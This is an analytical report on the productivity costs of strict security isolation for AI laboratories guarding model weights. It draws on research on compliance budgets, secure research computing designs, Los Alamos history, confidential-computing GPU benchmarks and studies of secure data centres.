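The hospital fieldwork includes a similar, real case. One physician's dictation system timed out after five minutes, and logging back in took a minute. He estimated that he spent almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day logging in. At that rate, this single control required close to 90 logins a day, or one every nine or ten minutes.

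### Later support and later doubts

Recent work supports parts of this mechanism, though none of it measures a threshold. *MORPHEUS* (2025), a review of human factors in security, cites findings that users put in less effort when they face unmanageable demands, and that employees who see colleagues or supervisors break security rules become more inclined to break them too. It also reports higher adherence in bureaucratic cultures that value following norms. Copying could therefore spread workarounds in a lax team and discourage them in a strict one.

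*When technology is not enough* (2025) is based on interviews with 30 employees in two countries at a safety-critical industrial organisation. They generally saw cybersecurity as a priority for their teams and managers, but named workload and deadlines among the obstacles. The multinational's staff likewise cared about security but ran short of time for it. *Confident yet Concerned* (2026) applies the idea of a compliance budget to computing students but notes that students do not face the same demands as employees, so it is weak evidence about isolated laboratories.

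A broader review, *Variables influencing information security*, gives more reason for doubt. It covers 29 studies and more than 60 possible influences on whether employees comply. No single influence or theory stood out. Each explained only a small part of the differences between people, and results for the same influence often varied widely between studies. Effort is therefore probably one cause among many, and a laboratory with painless controls would still have some rule-breakers. *A Study of Authentication in Daily Life*, another diary project, found that participants' habits and opinions about logging in varied widely, which casts doubt on whether any one solution would please everyone. If researchers' tolerance for burdensome controls varies as much, a control that most of them accept could still push a few into carrying memory sticks, and one such lapse may be enough for an attacker.

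### Staff with more to lose

The main objection to the theory is that most of the people studied had little to fear from breaking security rules. They worked in ordinary offices or in hospitals where workarounds went unpunished. Someone with a government clearance may lose her career for using an unapproved memory stick and, in serious cases, may go to prison. Adams and Sasse conceded in 1999 that simply restricting access to authenticated users "may work well in military environments", but argued that it did not suit companies that rely on teamwork and shared responsibility.

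A hypothetical calculation shows how much penalties could matter. Suppose a researcher values her clearance at two years' work, about 4,000 hours, and believes that one bypass in 10,000 would lead to her losing it. Her expected loss from a bypass is 0.4 hours, or 24 minutes. That is enough to stop her from skipping a 12-minute form, but not a three-day wait. If she believes that guards catch one bypass in 100, her expected loss rises to 40 hours, and she waits the three days.

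Real employees do not seem to multiply the severity of a punishment by its likelihood. *Do it or else*, a study of an organisation with a robust security programme, found that employees who expected harsher sanctions were more willing to follow policy, while the perceived certainty of punishment made no significant difference. This supports the objection, because it suggests the threat of ruin could deter people even where detection is rare. But the study measured what employees intended to do, and the staff of the multinational also intended to be secure, so intentions may not predict behaviour.

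Isolation also removes many ways to cheat, such as sending files over a network, that the office controls in these studies leave open. Kirlappos and colleagues accept that hard technical barriers may prevent shadow security, though they expect such barriers to cause resentment and alienate staff further. A laboratory might reasonably accept some resentment to protect its model weights, provided that its researchers don't leave.

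Defenders of the theory can reply that discipline changes the form of non-compliance more than its amount. In *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), Wong and Gerras, two former officers teaching at the US Army War College, argued that dishonesty was common in the army despite its strict discipline, and that the army itself encouraged much of it. They spoke to "scores of officers", according to Army Times' *Army officers admit to and defend their lying* (2015), and collected accounts of dishonest training records and incomplete inventories. The army passed requirements down whether or not units could meet them all. An earlier War College study had counted 297 days of mandatory training a year to fit into 256 available days. No penalty could make a unit complete all that training, so officers falsely reported that it was done.

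This reply works well against rules that nobody can fully obey. A strict regime with such rules produces clean paperwork, but its managers may know less than they would under a lenient regime in which people complain. The reply works less well against rules that only slow work down. Carrying an unapproved device into a SCIF is a much bigger step than falsifying a training record, and the officers' accounts don't show that cleared staff routinely take it.

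AI laboratories fall between the office and the SCIF. They can dismiss a researcher who brings in a software package to save three days, but she probably wouldn't face prosecution, and a competitor might hire her. The SL5 draft relies on private vetting, which lacks the full force of a government clearance. The objection is therefore strongest for intelligence agencies, and a laboratory that copied their rules without their penalties should expect its staff to bypass the rules more often than agency staff do.

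### What would refute the theory

The compliance budget is hard to disprove because, as Steves and colleagues acknowledge, users cannot put a number on their own budget. If staff bypass a rule, a defender of the idea can say that they had crossed their threshold, and if staff obey it, that they hadn't reached it yet. A fair test requires predicting beforehand whether staff will comply.

The most distinctive prediction is that all controls draw on one budget, so adding one control makes people less likely to comply with the others. A laboratory could test this by introducing a tedious door procedure for randomly chosen teams while leaving the import rules and penalties unchanged for everyone. It would count unapproved memory sticks through unannounced inspections because, on this view, questionnaires and compliance forms are unreliable. If the teams with the slower doors carried in no more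 sticks than the others over a year or two, that would be strong evidence against a shared budget, although people might still skip individual rules that annoyed them.

For the staff who matter most to SL5, years of independent inspections that found very few bypasses at a facility with burdensome, strictly enforced controls would refute the theory. Experiments that staff had abandoned would not save it, because they would show only that isolation had hindered research while the controls still worked.

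## The view that the cost can be designed down

Many people who build secure research systems agree that burdensome controls drive staff to workarounds, but they blame poor design rather than isolation. In their view, a researcher waits three days for a software package because nobody set up a library inside the boundary, and walks to a locker every morning because her employer guards harmless data as strictly as dangerous data. They think better design would prevent much of the lost productivity, and so would starting the work before the threat becomes urgent.

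Arenas, Atkins and colleagues (2019) make this argument in detail in *Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud*, based on environments they designed at the Alan Turing Institute, a British data science institute. They list the "workaround breach", such as a researcher copying a dataset to a personal device, among the dangers they design against. They also hold themselves morally responsible for breaches caused by researchers avoiding a secure facility, even if the rules required its use. They therefore treat ease of use as a security measure, but they accept that better security almost always makes a system slower or harder to use.

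### Matching controls to the work

The Turing design sorts research into five tiers and adds controls as the material becomes more sensitive:

| | Tiers 0 and 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical material | Public data, or work meant for publication | Records with names replaced by codes | Personal or commercially sensitive data | Data that could endanger people or attract state attackers |
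| Internet access from inside | Yes | No | No | No |
| Software | Anything on the internet | Internal copy of the public library, up to six weeks old | Approved packages only | Approved packages only |
| Researcher's computer | Any | Any | Managed by the institution | Managed by the institution |
| Place of work | Anywhere | Anywhere, through the institution's network | Office with controlled entry | Secure room without phones |
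| Copying text out | Allowed | Forbidden but possible | Blocked | Blocked |

The tier applies to a stage of a project rather than to a dataset. A team might replace the names in hospital records with codes in Tier 3, then spend months analysing the coded records in Tier 2, where researchers can work from home on their own laptops and avoid most of the entry and setup burden. Arenas and colleagues consider the step from Tier 2 to Tier 3 the most significant for both productivity and risk.

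The project leader and a representative of the data supplier each choose a tier separately, as does an independent referee from Tier 2 up. If they cannot agree and the project goes ahead anyway, the highest proposed tier applies. The referee is included because data suppliers are barely affected by the researchers' lost time, while researchers bear less of the risk of a leak.

The remaining risk is that they all choose too low a tier. Records that looked anonymous may identify people once someone combines them with other data. An AI laboratory would have the same problem if an experiment on a small model produced a technique worth stealing, because the idea would already be on ordinary laptops.

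Each stage gets its own environment. Administrators create these environments by running scripts that specify the servers, storage and network rules, so new projects can start sooner. But Arenas and colleagues warn that if the web application that manages the environments is badly built, an attacker could gain control over every project's data.

### Getting software in and results out

An internal mirror is a copy of a public software library kept inside the boundary. A researcher installs a package with the same command she would use outside, and the mirror also supplies the package's dependencies. With a full mirror, she no longer has to file a request and wait for each package, though her tools may be up to six weeks old.

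Briefly delaying new package releases gives people outside time to discover malicious ones. A long delay also keeps out security fixes, so Arenas and colleagues would fast-track the critical ones. The delay does not stop an attacker who hid code in a popular package long ago. That code could not contact its author over the internet, but it could still corrupt results. From Tier 3 up, the mirror holds only packages that meet tests such as a large user community, available source code and frequent updates. Researchers who depend on new or obscure packages would have to wait again.

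Software that the mirror lacks, including the researcher's own code, enters through an airlock. The researcher gets temporary permission to write files to a storage area but not to read from it. Once she has delivered the files, she loses access and a review begins. If the files pass, the storage area becomes readable, but not writable, from inside the environment. In Tier 2 the project leader alone can approve the software, while Tiers 3 and 4 also require the referee's approval. When a team knows in advance what software it needs, administrators can avoid the airlock by installing it on a machine that has internet access but no sensitive data, then moving that machine into the environment permanently.

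Exports go through a new classification, and the reviewers see both the result and the script that produced it. Arenas and colleagues suggest two ways to shorten the wait. Data suppliers can approve expected outputs, such as summary statistics, at the start, so the team does not have to ask them each time. Programme managers can also stand in for a referee when none is available in time.

The Turing design does not include a guaranteed response time, which would need spare reviewers. If one reviewer can clear an average of ten requests a day, and arrivals and review times both vary at random, the simplest queueing model gives an average turnaround of 1 ÷ (10 − requests received per day) working days. With nine requests a day, the average turnaround is one day, and with nine and a half it is two. With five it is about an hour and a half, but the reviewer is idle half the time. A laboratory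 with expensive researchers and chips could easily justify paying for that idle time, but the Turing design relies on unpaid volunteers, who would find a deadline hard to keep.

With a faster export lane, a hurried reviewer may still miss something. Reviewers also do not know how to check some exports. Arenas and colleagues knew of no guidelines for checking the outputs of complex machine-learning methods, and they called the question of whether a trained neural network leaks its training data "a very subtle one".

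### Duke's virtual machines

Duke University built its Protected Network partly to replace air-gapped single machines. Projects get virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a pool of hardware, so administrators can add memory or processors when an analysis grows. One project on US federal personnel records began with a stand-alone database server that was hard to expand. In summer 2017 staff set up Apache Spark, which spreads data processing over many machines, although nobody had foreseen the need for it. With an air-gapped machine, the team would have had to buy hardware or do without.

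This design mainly reduces tool lag, but it also makes entry easier. Researchers log in over the network through a few monitored gateways, with a password and a second proof of identity. In the section run by Duke's social science institute, most researchers see only a remote desktop with copy and paste switched off, and cannot take data out. Data stewards, usually project leaders or data managers, get a less restricted connection from university-managed computers.

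Unlike an air-gapped machine, these gateways can be attacked over a network. A protected virtual machine may also share a physical computer with unprotected ones, so a flaw in the software that separates them could let an intruder move from one to another. Duke can dedicate whole computers to the protected network, but this loses some flexibility. DeLong and colleagues report that the network had supported about 200 projects and groups since 2011, but they do not measure how much time it saved researchers.

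The personnel project also created synthetic data, artificial records that statistically resemble the real ones, so that researchers could do more of their work outside the strictest controls. They can explore the synthetic data under looser rules, then use a verification server to run the same analysis on the real records and report how closely the results match. Each comparison may reveal a little about real employees, so the team planned to cap the total disclosure from these checks.

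### Separating users at Lincoln Laboratory

*HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (Prout, Reuther and colleagues, 2024) describes a supercomputer at MIT Lincoln Laboratory that many researchers share. Almost all of them write code, but few are security experts. The operators cannot expect to make every program safe, so they try to make each user feel like the only person on the machine.

A user who lists the running programs sees only her own. Once one of her jobs starts on a node, one of the system's many computers, the scheduler keeps other users' jobs off that node. The system clears the memory of its graphics chips before another user gets them. When one program tries to connect to another over the network, a firewall checks who owns each. It allows the connection if the same user owns both, or if the user making the connection belongs to a project group that the receiving program accepts.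 The firewall checks only new connections, so it doesn't inspect data during a transfer.

This reduces the import and setup burden, because researchers can run untested code without waiting for a review. It also reduces the damage from undiscovered flaws. When a vulnerability in the scheduling software became public in 2020, Lincoln's machines were already protected because they hid each user's programs from other users.

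Sharing takes more effort because users can exchange files only through approved project groups, and a data steward decides who joins. Prout and colleagues accept that some users may find this bureaucratic, but see such complaints as a chance to teach people how to handle data properly. A few leaks remain between users, including file names in shared folders and some direct connections over the high-speed network. The design also does not stop a disloyal member of a project group from reading everything the group shares. It would suit an AI laboratory as an inner layer, with other controls on what enters and leaves the building.

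### Open discussion inside the fence at Los Alamos

The best-known attempt to combine secrecy with free discussion was at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted strict compartmentalisation. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, wanted scientists to talk freely inside the laboratory and, in return, accepted tight controls around it.

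The outer controls at Los Alamos were severe, according to the US Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*. Military police guarded a fence more than nine feet high around the technical area, censors read personal mail, and residents could at first leave the vicinity only in emergencies. Oppenheimer's rules of June 1943 let anyone inside see written material that could help them work more effectively. The rules did not regulate conversation beyond urging people to think before they spoke. The laboratory also started a technical colloquium, which soon became weekly.

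Groves complained that the colloquium dealt too much with the project as a whole. He and Oppenheimer compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians. Groves still forbade discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at the Chicago and Oak Ridge sites, although Los Alamos badly needed that information. *Documents from Restricted Data*, an online collection of historical papers, presents Oppenheimer's memo on the rules as a middle ground between the scientists' wish for total exchange and Groves's "stifling compartmentalization". The Nuclear Museum describes this openness as a privilege of the top scientists at Los Alamos, while other Manhattan Project workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors.

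Leo Szilard, a physicist at the Chicago laboratory, spoke out against compartmentalisation. According to the Department of Energy, Groves regarded him as troublesome at best and an enemy agent at worst. *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg 1995) says Groves understood that the scientists' work was crucial but only one of many critical components of a much larger operation. Groves did not put secrecy above everything else. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* quotes him recalling that "speed of accomplishment was paramount". He cleared Oppenheimer even though an army investigator had reported that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the Communist Party.

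Both men may have been right about the work they knew best. A plant operator could run a machine without knowing its purpose, while a physicist with a hard design problem might need an idea from another group. AI research is more like the physicist's work, which favours a strong outer boundary with few compartments inside.

That arrangement made communication easier but entry, travel and recruitment harder. It also left the laboratory vulnerable to security breaches by its own staff. Patrols confiscated about thirty documents a week, many of which scientists had forgotten to lock away. Two scientists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, separately passed information about the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. Stricter compartmentalization might have limited what they could reveal, or might have delayed the bomb, but the history of one laboratory is not enough to determine how large either effect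 would have been.

### Preparing before the connection closes

Los Alamos was a new laboratory, so its staff arrived knowing they would be isolated. An AI developer would be cutting off people who already use the internet all day. Yonatan Cale's short post *Things I’d suggest to an AI lab CISO* (chief information security officer) recommends finding out beforehand what employees would miss. With their consent, the laboratory would log which websites they use and look for an alternative to each. It could download Wikipedia, for example, and buy some employees a separate computer for social media.

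Cale also suggests testing secure ways to access model weights while the laboratory can still tolerate failures. Engineers would try a first version and complain about the friction, then go back to their usual method while the security team built a better version. If the laboratory waited until the threat was urgent, it would have to force engineers to use whatever it could build quickly.

These ideas mainly reduce tool lag and the need for imports. They are inexpensive, but Cale offers them as toy examples, without evidence of how much time they would save. No one can predict from a log of past browsing what a researcher will need next year, and a downloaded site goes out of date. The log would also need protection, since an attacker could use it to identify which websites to compromise to reach the engineers.

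The SL5 Task Force applies the same principle to buildings and chips. It wants laboratories to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to, so the draft standard starts with the work that takes longest. Thiergart and colleagues add that laboratories must approach chip makers while a new chip is still being designed, because its security features take years to develop.

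Researchers could work much as before until activation, and a laboratory that had built shielded rooms would not have to use them. But the weights would have weaker protection in the meantime, and an air gap added later could not recover a stolen copy. The laboratory would have to decide at least six months before it had a model that needed SL5. Its staff would also have to work with the full set of controls for the first time under pressure, unless it had run trials of the kind Cale suggests.

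### Does every convenience help an attacker?

Critics of these designs can object that each convenience reopens a path that isolation had closed. A mirror brings in outside code, a remote desktop gives intruders a login page to attack, and a fast export lane can let secrets out a little at a time. The designers know about these risks. For example, Arenas and colleagues wanted to offer command-line access to their isolated environments because many data scientists prefer it, but it makes copying files out so easy that they could not recommend it for Tier 2 and above.

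Supporters of this view reply that a convenient path should be compared with what staff would do without it. A researcher who has no mirror may carry in an unscanned memory stick, whereas administrators can monitor and filter a mirror. Some improvements, such as giving a project a larger machine or hiding one user's programs from another, open no new path.

This approach works well where the main dangers are impatient staff and ordinary criminals. It is weaker against a state that can buy an unknown flaw in the gateway. The Tier 3 threat model explicitly excludes state attackers. Tier 4 includes them, but its main additional defence is a more secure room, and researchers still use a remote desktop and a mirror. Arenas and colleagues give no evidence that this would be enough, and RAND's description of top-priority state operations suggests it would not. A laboratory aiming for SL5 could safely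 adopt the improvements that open no path into or out of the isolated system, but it would have to give up or heavily restrict many of the others.

### How much encrypted computing slows the chips

Hardware can provide some protection without requiring staff to do anything. In confidential computing, the processor and the AI chip keep data in protected areas, encrypt what passes between them, and produce a signed report of the software they are running. An administrator who controls the server, or an intruder who has taken it over, should be unable to read the weights. This could reduce the number of people a laboratory has to trust.

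The main loss is in computing speed. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) and *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) both measure it on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. The two teams work at Confidential.ai and Phala, companies with an interest in the technology, but both published unfavorable results as well as favorable ones.

| Work with encryption switched on | Slowdown | Measured by |
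|---|---|---|
| One chip generating text, unmodified software | 34–39% less output | Asad and Grunseid |
| One chip generating text, modified software | About 1% less output or better | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight chips, modified software, long answers | About 3% less output | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight chips, modified software, short answers | About 14% less output | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight chips training a model with 16-bit numbers | 11–13% more time | Asad and Grunseid |
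| Eight chips training a model with 8-bit numbers | 24% more time | Asad and Grunseid |
| One chip generating text, default settings | 13–27% less output | Yin and Wang |

Calculations inside the chip are hardly affected. Yin and Wang found that a standard matrix multiplication ran at 99.8 per cent of normal speed. The delay comes from crossing the encrypted boundary. Asad and Grunseid measured about 12 extra microseconds each time the main processor sent the chip a piece of work. One widely used program did this about 185 times for each step of text generation, which added roughly 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Bundling the work into a single submission removes most of the delay, and in an artificial test it cut the extra time per step from 141 per cent to 4 per cent.

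Yin and Wang recovered 57 per cent of the lost output in one test by changing a single setting. The program normally saves time by overlapping several data transfers, but the encrypted channel handles them one at a time, so trying to overlap them only adds work. They also cut a large model's loading time from 287 to 8.4 seconds with a loader designed for the encrypted channel. Most of their figures come from single runs, so the large differences are more reliable than the small ones.

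These results strongly support the view that poor design causes much of the loss, at least when running models. But the loss is greater on faster chips. The same software lost about 10 per cent on a less powerful Blackwell card and about 26 per cent on the B300, which finishes its calculations sooner but waits just as long at the boundary. On the older H100, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports a fairly stable loss of throughput, although the larger of two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests when encryption was on.

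The slowdown in training is harder to reduce with software, because the chips must constantly exchange encrypted data. Asad and Grunseid tested eight chips in one machine, while frontier training runs use many machines. Encryption blocks the usual direct transfers between chips in different machines and forces the data through the main processors. Neither team measured how much this rerouting slows training, so a laboratory cannot assume a full training run would take only 13 per cent longer.

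Encrypted mode also disables detailed timing and tracing of work on the chip, since these could reveal protected data. A researcher whose program is slow would have to infer the cause from outside, or test the program first on an unprotected machine.

The protection has improved but is still incomplete. The H100 did not encrypt its own memory or the links between chips, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) describes an NVIDIA mode for multi-chip training that assumed those links were secure. Blackwell encrypts the links, but sources disagree about its memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* says the memory is encrypted, while Yin and Wang say that access controls guard it instead. That difference would matter if a thief could probe the chip directly. Thiergart and colleagues point out that chip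 makers exclude physical attacks from the threats they design for, so a laboratory relying on these chips for protection against a state would still need guarded buildings and shielded racks.

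## How much work is lost in secure facilities

No published study seems to compare the hours researchers need to do the same work inside and outside a SCIF. Engineers can make that kind of comparison for chips by running the same job with encryption on and off, and can report the difference to within a percentage point or so. The evidence on people consists of a handful of policy papers that assume work is lost, some surveys of Pentagon computer users, two competing estimates for a laboratory that shut down in 2004, and careful studies by economists of how secrecy affects research output.

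### Counting minutes and days

The loss is easiest to compare across facilities as a share of the working week. For each kind of interruption, multiply the number of times it happens by the extra minutes it takes compared with a connected workstation. Then add up the results and divide by the minutes in the week:

share of week lost = sum of (occurrences × extra minutes) ÷ working minutes

The numbers below are invented, for a researcher who works 40 hours, or 2,400 minutes.

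| Interruption | Times a week | Extra minutes each | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking something up | 60 | 1.5 | 90 |
| Importing software or data | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Exporting a result | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Entry and exit, per day | 5 | 16 | 80 |
| Total | | | 240 |

She loses 240 of 2,400 minutes, or 10 per cent. The lookups take only 90 seconds each, but together they take more time than the imports and the export combined, so a good reference library inside the boundary might help her more than a simpler import form. A loss of this size is plausible, since the hospital physician with the five-minute timeout estimated that he was losing about a tenth of his day to that control alone.

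The table includes only hands-on time. Suppose each import request also takes two working days to come back, and she makes the second request after the first has arrived. She then has a request pending for 1,920 of her 2,400 minutes. If she can fill three-quarters of that time with equally useful work, she loses the other 480 minutes, twice the hands-on total, and her overall loss rises from 10 to 30 per cent. In this example, she loses more time to waiting than to all the tasks in the table if more than an eighth of the waiting time is wasted.

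A worse flaw is that the formula counts only what people still do. If an extra 90 seconds per lookup leads her to skip 40 of her 60 lookups, the recorded loss on that row falls from 90 minutes to 30, although she now learns less. When friction stops people from trying at all, an activity log records no delay. Detecting that loss requires measuring what researchers produce.

The time lost in a secure facility also depends on the tools that connected workers have outside it. When those tools improve, the loss grows even if nothing inside the facility changes, so an old measurement of SCIF work would probably understate the loss today.

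### What intelligence agencies know about their own rooms

US intelligence agencies have used SCIFs for decades and ought to have the best figures on lost work, but they have published very few. RAND's *Moving to the Unclassified* (Weinbaum, Chan and colleagues, 2018) looked at how the agencies could do some of their work elsewhere. The researchers reviewed earlier studies of telework, examined seven federal agencies that already worked outside government facilities, and interviewed staff at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses maps and satellite images. They found that agency policies, technology and managers' doubts about people they could not see made it hard to do unclassified work outside SCIFs, but no law prohibited it.

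Weinbaum and colleagues listed benefits of moving staff out of secure facilities, such as better access to outside experts and easier recruitment and retention, but their published findings gave no figure for the work lost inside. They also warned that the move might not save money, because agencies would have to buy remote log-on systems and ways to transfer files between networks. They suggested that agencies consider moving unclassified functions off classified systems and making chat, shared calendars and project tracking available on unclassified ones. Staff had evidently been doing some ordinary office work under rules meant for classified material, which may explain some of the lost time.

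After the pandemic emptied many secure facilities, Linnebur, Callsen and colleagues (2020) argued in *The Future of the IC Workplace* that intelligence agencies should not simply fill them again. Their paper was written for MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government. They assert that closed networks hamper collaboration with the armed forces, industry and universities, and that agencies lose skilled people to companies with fewer restrictions and better pay, but they measure neither effect. Their firmest comparison is that a SCIF costs roughly twice as much per square foot as a standard office, which does not show how much slower a laboratory's researchers would work in one.

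Linnebur and colleagues also report that in May 2020 the director of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, told all supervisors to develop unclassified projects that would fill 20 per cent of each employee's schedule. This comes closer to a measurement, but it doesn't show that a fifth of the work had never needed a SCIF. The supervisors had to come up with the projects, and some may have been less valuable than the classified work they displaced.

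*Reimagining the SCIF Life* (2023), published by the Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), an association with more than 160 member organisations in the field, makes the strongest claim about productivity. It reports that productivity and morale rose when the pandemic allowed more flexible work, but it gives no data. It acknowledges that none of the many studies of remote work had looked closely at cleared intelligence staff. The implied comparison is also poor, because agencies sent home the tasks that could safely be done there. People at home were therefore doing different work from those who stayed in secure facilities, and everyone was working under emergency conditions.

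INSA gives more useful detail. It reports that research and development staff constantly need to move data from unclassified to secure networks, and that the obstacles differ between companies and agencies. It also reports that the rules for registering medical devices are so confusing that some employees may turn down a site visit rather than go through the process. No log would record this small loss of work, because the visit never takes place.

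The association (INSA) also suggests paying a bonus of 25 per cent or more to people who spend at least three-quarters of the month in a SCIF. A laboratory budgeting for isolation might want to allow for similar compensation for the inconvenience, although INSA did not derive the figure from wages. Even a figure based on wages would measure how much people dislike working in a SCIF, which may not affect how well they work there.

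INSA's vice president for policy, Larry Hanauer, made a related case to Federal News Network for shared SCIFs closer to where people live. He said that long commutes to one particular building make cleared staff harder to hire and keep, and that technology firms can offer twice the salary with no clearance process. Commuting mostly uses up employees' own time, so the formula above would not capture it. Its effect would be unfilled positions, and Hanauer gave no figure for those either.

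GAO examined whether SCIFs are accessible to people with disabilities and found that the government's central database of SCIFs was incomplete. It did not measure lost time. Officials who lack a full list of SCIFs are unlikely to know how much work people get done in them. The Senate's draft intelligence bill for fiscal 2023 would have required a report on how fully agencies and contractors use their SCIFs, according to Federal News Network.

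The loss could still be large. People with long experience of SCIFs agree that some work is lost, and they describe the loss in similar terms. But many of them were arguing for more flexible work, and their papers don't show whether the loss is 5 per cent or 50. Volkov and colleagues asked how much a SCIF would slow auditors down, and the intelligence agencies have not answered that any better than anyone else has.

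### Months before the first day

Unlike the illustrative researcher, a new hire may still need a clearance. At the end of 2024, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets most US federal staff and contractors, reported that top secret cases took around eight months on average, excluding the slowest tenth. That figure is two years old, and it measures elapsed time rather than lost work, because applicants usually have something else to do while they wait, often in another job.

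The loss to the employer depends on how long people stay. If a post is empty for eight months before a researcher starts, and she then stays for four years, the employer loses 14 per cent of the whole period. If she leaves after 16 months, it loses a third. A frontier AI laboratory should expect to lose a larger share than an intelligence agency, because its staff can easily find work at a competitor.

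Employers can recover part of this time. Linnebur and colleagues recommend giving new hires unclassified work or training during their background checks, as contractors already did. An AI laboratory could likewise start people on small or already public models. This requires enough worthwhile work outside the boundary, which is less likely if the laboratory protects more of its research. This approach also doesn't help recruit people who never apply. A SCIF manager quoted by INSA said it was very hard to attract people who could earn more working from home without restrictions on their private lives.

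### Slow computers at the Pentagon

In January 2022 Michael Kanaan, who worked on AI for the Air Force, published an open letter about computers at the US Defense Department. He described emails that took an hour to send and spreadsheets that froze the machine, and repeated the demand "Fix our computers". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, other employees echoed his claim that the Pentagon had lost "hundreds of thousands" of working hours in a year. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, replied that he had not seen conditions as extreme as those in the letter, but agreed that the tools had to improve.

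The figure in the letter is an assertion, and it is surprisingly low. The department has more than two million uniformed and civilian staff, so even 900,000 lost hours a year would be less than half an hour per person. If the frozen spreadsheets were at all typical, the true total must have been far higher.

Two later surveys measured opinions of Pentagon IT, so their results can't be converted into hours of lost work. Government Executive (2023) reports that the Defense Business Board, an advisory panel, found that 80 per cent of users of one Pentagon IT provider rated their experience as average or below. A General Services Administration survey in the same year found only about 26 per cent of the department's staff dissatisfied with IT support and 27 per cent with their equipment, and more people were satisfied than not. The results conflict less than they appear to, because the first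 figure groups "average" ratings with the lower ones.

Some Navy staff, including senior people in the Pentagon, had been planning their mornings around computers that took ten minutes to start. Ten minutes is 2 per cent of an eight-hour day, or about 37 hours over a year of 220 working days. In pilot projects, the Navy found that fairly simple software changes cut the start time to about 30 seconds, according to Federal News Network.

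This supports the designers' argument that organisations tolerate losses they could easily remove. But it is weak evidence about isolation, because the Navy compared its computers before and after a repair, not isolated machines with connected ones. Surveys of researchers in a SCIF will have the same problem, because the researchers will blame the room for delays caused by an old processor.

### The disks that never existed

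The clearest case of a security procedure stopping work is at Los Alamos. In July 2004, staff in its weapons programme could not find two classified disks listed in their inventory. That same month, a laser injured a student's eye. The director, Peter Nanos, suspended almost all work at the laboratory, which had more than 10,000 people. Low-risk work resumed fairly soon, but managers had to review more hazardous activities before restarting them, and some stayed closed into 2005. Investigators concluded that the disks had never existed. The inventory listed them because someone had prepared bar-code labels that were never attached to disks.

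The laboratory put the loss at about $121 million. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the federal body that oversees it, estimated up to $370 million, about three times as much, although both had access to the accounts. Congressional auditors reviewed the episode in 2005 but left the total uncertain.

Such a gap can arise solely from how waiting time is counted. Physicists who could not run an experiment could still write up old results, attend safety training or revise their procedures. One accountant might count all their pay for that time as lost, and another only part of it. In the invented week above, the same choice made the difference between a 10 per cent loss and a 30 per cent loss.

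Los Alamos had a budget of roughly $2.2 billion a year, so the shutdown cost it between 5 and 17 per cent of a year's spending. Not all of this loss was due to security, because Nanos was also responding to the injury. One shutdown of this size per decade would cost an average of about 0.5 to 1.7 per cent a year, well below the cost of routine friction in the illustration. But that average understates the harm to an AI developer whose lead over its rivals may be only a few months.

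The inventory at Los Alamos was supposed to detect theft, but it could not distinguish a stolen disk from a clerical error, so the director had to treat the error as a theft. A laboratory behind an air gap would have many more chances to repeat this mistake, because staff could lose, or seem to lose, any disk they carry across the gap.

### A secure room nearby

Economists have studied a milder form of isolation with much better methods. The US Census Bureau holds confidential records on individual people and firms, and lets outside researchers analyse them in secure rooms called Federal Statistical Research Data Centers. The rooms have controlled doors, cameras and a Census employee on site, and the records stay on the Bureau's servers. Researchers must submit a proposal, pass a background check and swear an oath of confidentiality. Results can leave the room only after officials have reviewed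 them. Most of these controls resemble those at an SL5 AI laboratory, although the Census threat model does not include armed adversaries.

Between 1994 and 2019 the network grew to 31 centres, most of them at or near universities. In *How Does Data Access Shape Science?*, Nagaraj and Tranchero (2023) used the openings as a natural experiment. They followed 10,060 economists who work mainly with data and compared those whose university gained a centre with those whose university had none. They adjusted for each economist's usual publishing rate and for yearly trends among universities of similar rank.

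A centre on campus raised the number of papers using the confidential data by 116 to 118 per cent. It also raised publications in leading journals by about 18 per cent, from an average of 0.126 per economist per year to about 0.149. Economists without a local centre therefore published about 15 per cent less in those journals than they would have with one.

Nagaraj and Tranchero's measurement of how secure data centres affect research output is convincing because they checked in several ways whether the universities that won centres were improving anyway. Output was not rising faster at these universities before the centres opened. Theoretical economists, who have little use for Census records, gained nothing when a centre opened on their campus. The timing of the openings was also partly luck. Stanford, for example, had to wait until 2010 because nearby Berkeley already had a centre.

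Everyone in the study faced the same oath, cameras and review of results, whether the secure room was across the campus or in another state. The 18 per cent is therefore the gain from bringing a secure room closer. The study does not show how much more the economists would have produced with the records on their own laptops. An AI laboratory would need that comparison before moving its researchers from open desks into a Red Zone.

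Still, use of the data more than halves at 50 miles from a centre. *The Importance of Confidential Microdata for Economic Research* (Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero, 2026) reports one administrator's view that a one-hour commute is enough to stop a researcher from ever applying. The formula would predict that a two-hour round trip loses 25 per cent of an eight-hour day at the centre, but if the administrator is right, the whole project is lost.

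Well-funded researchers hire assistants, get them cleared and send them to the secure room in their place, which the rules allow. Researchers from outside the group of universities that runs a centre usually pay $15,000 to $20,000 a year to use it. Economists who publish with the data tend to be well established. Nagaraj and colleagues found that 59 per cent of papers using the data had an author who had already published in one of the five most prestigious journals, against 38 per cent of other papers.

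They also found that only 589 of 91,570 economics papers published between 1991 and 2019 used the restricted data. These papers were 50 per cent more likely to appear in a top-five journal than other papers by the same author, and they received 28 per cent more citations than that author's other papers in the same journal. This may suggest that the access rules prevent a good deal of valuable research, although the papers that were never written might have been less impressive than the published ones, because researchers facing a long application and a background check will probably save the effort for their best ideas.

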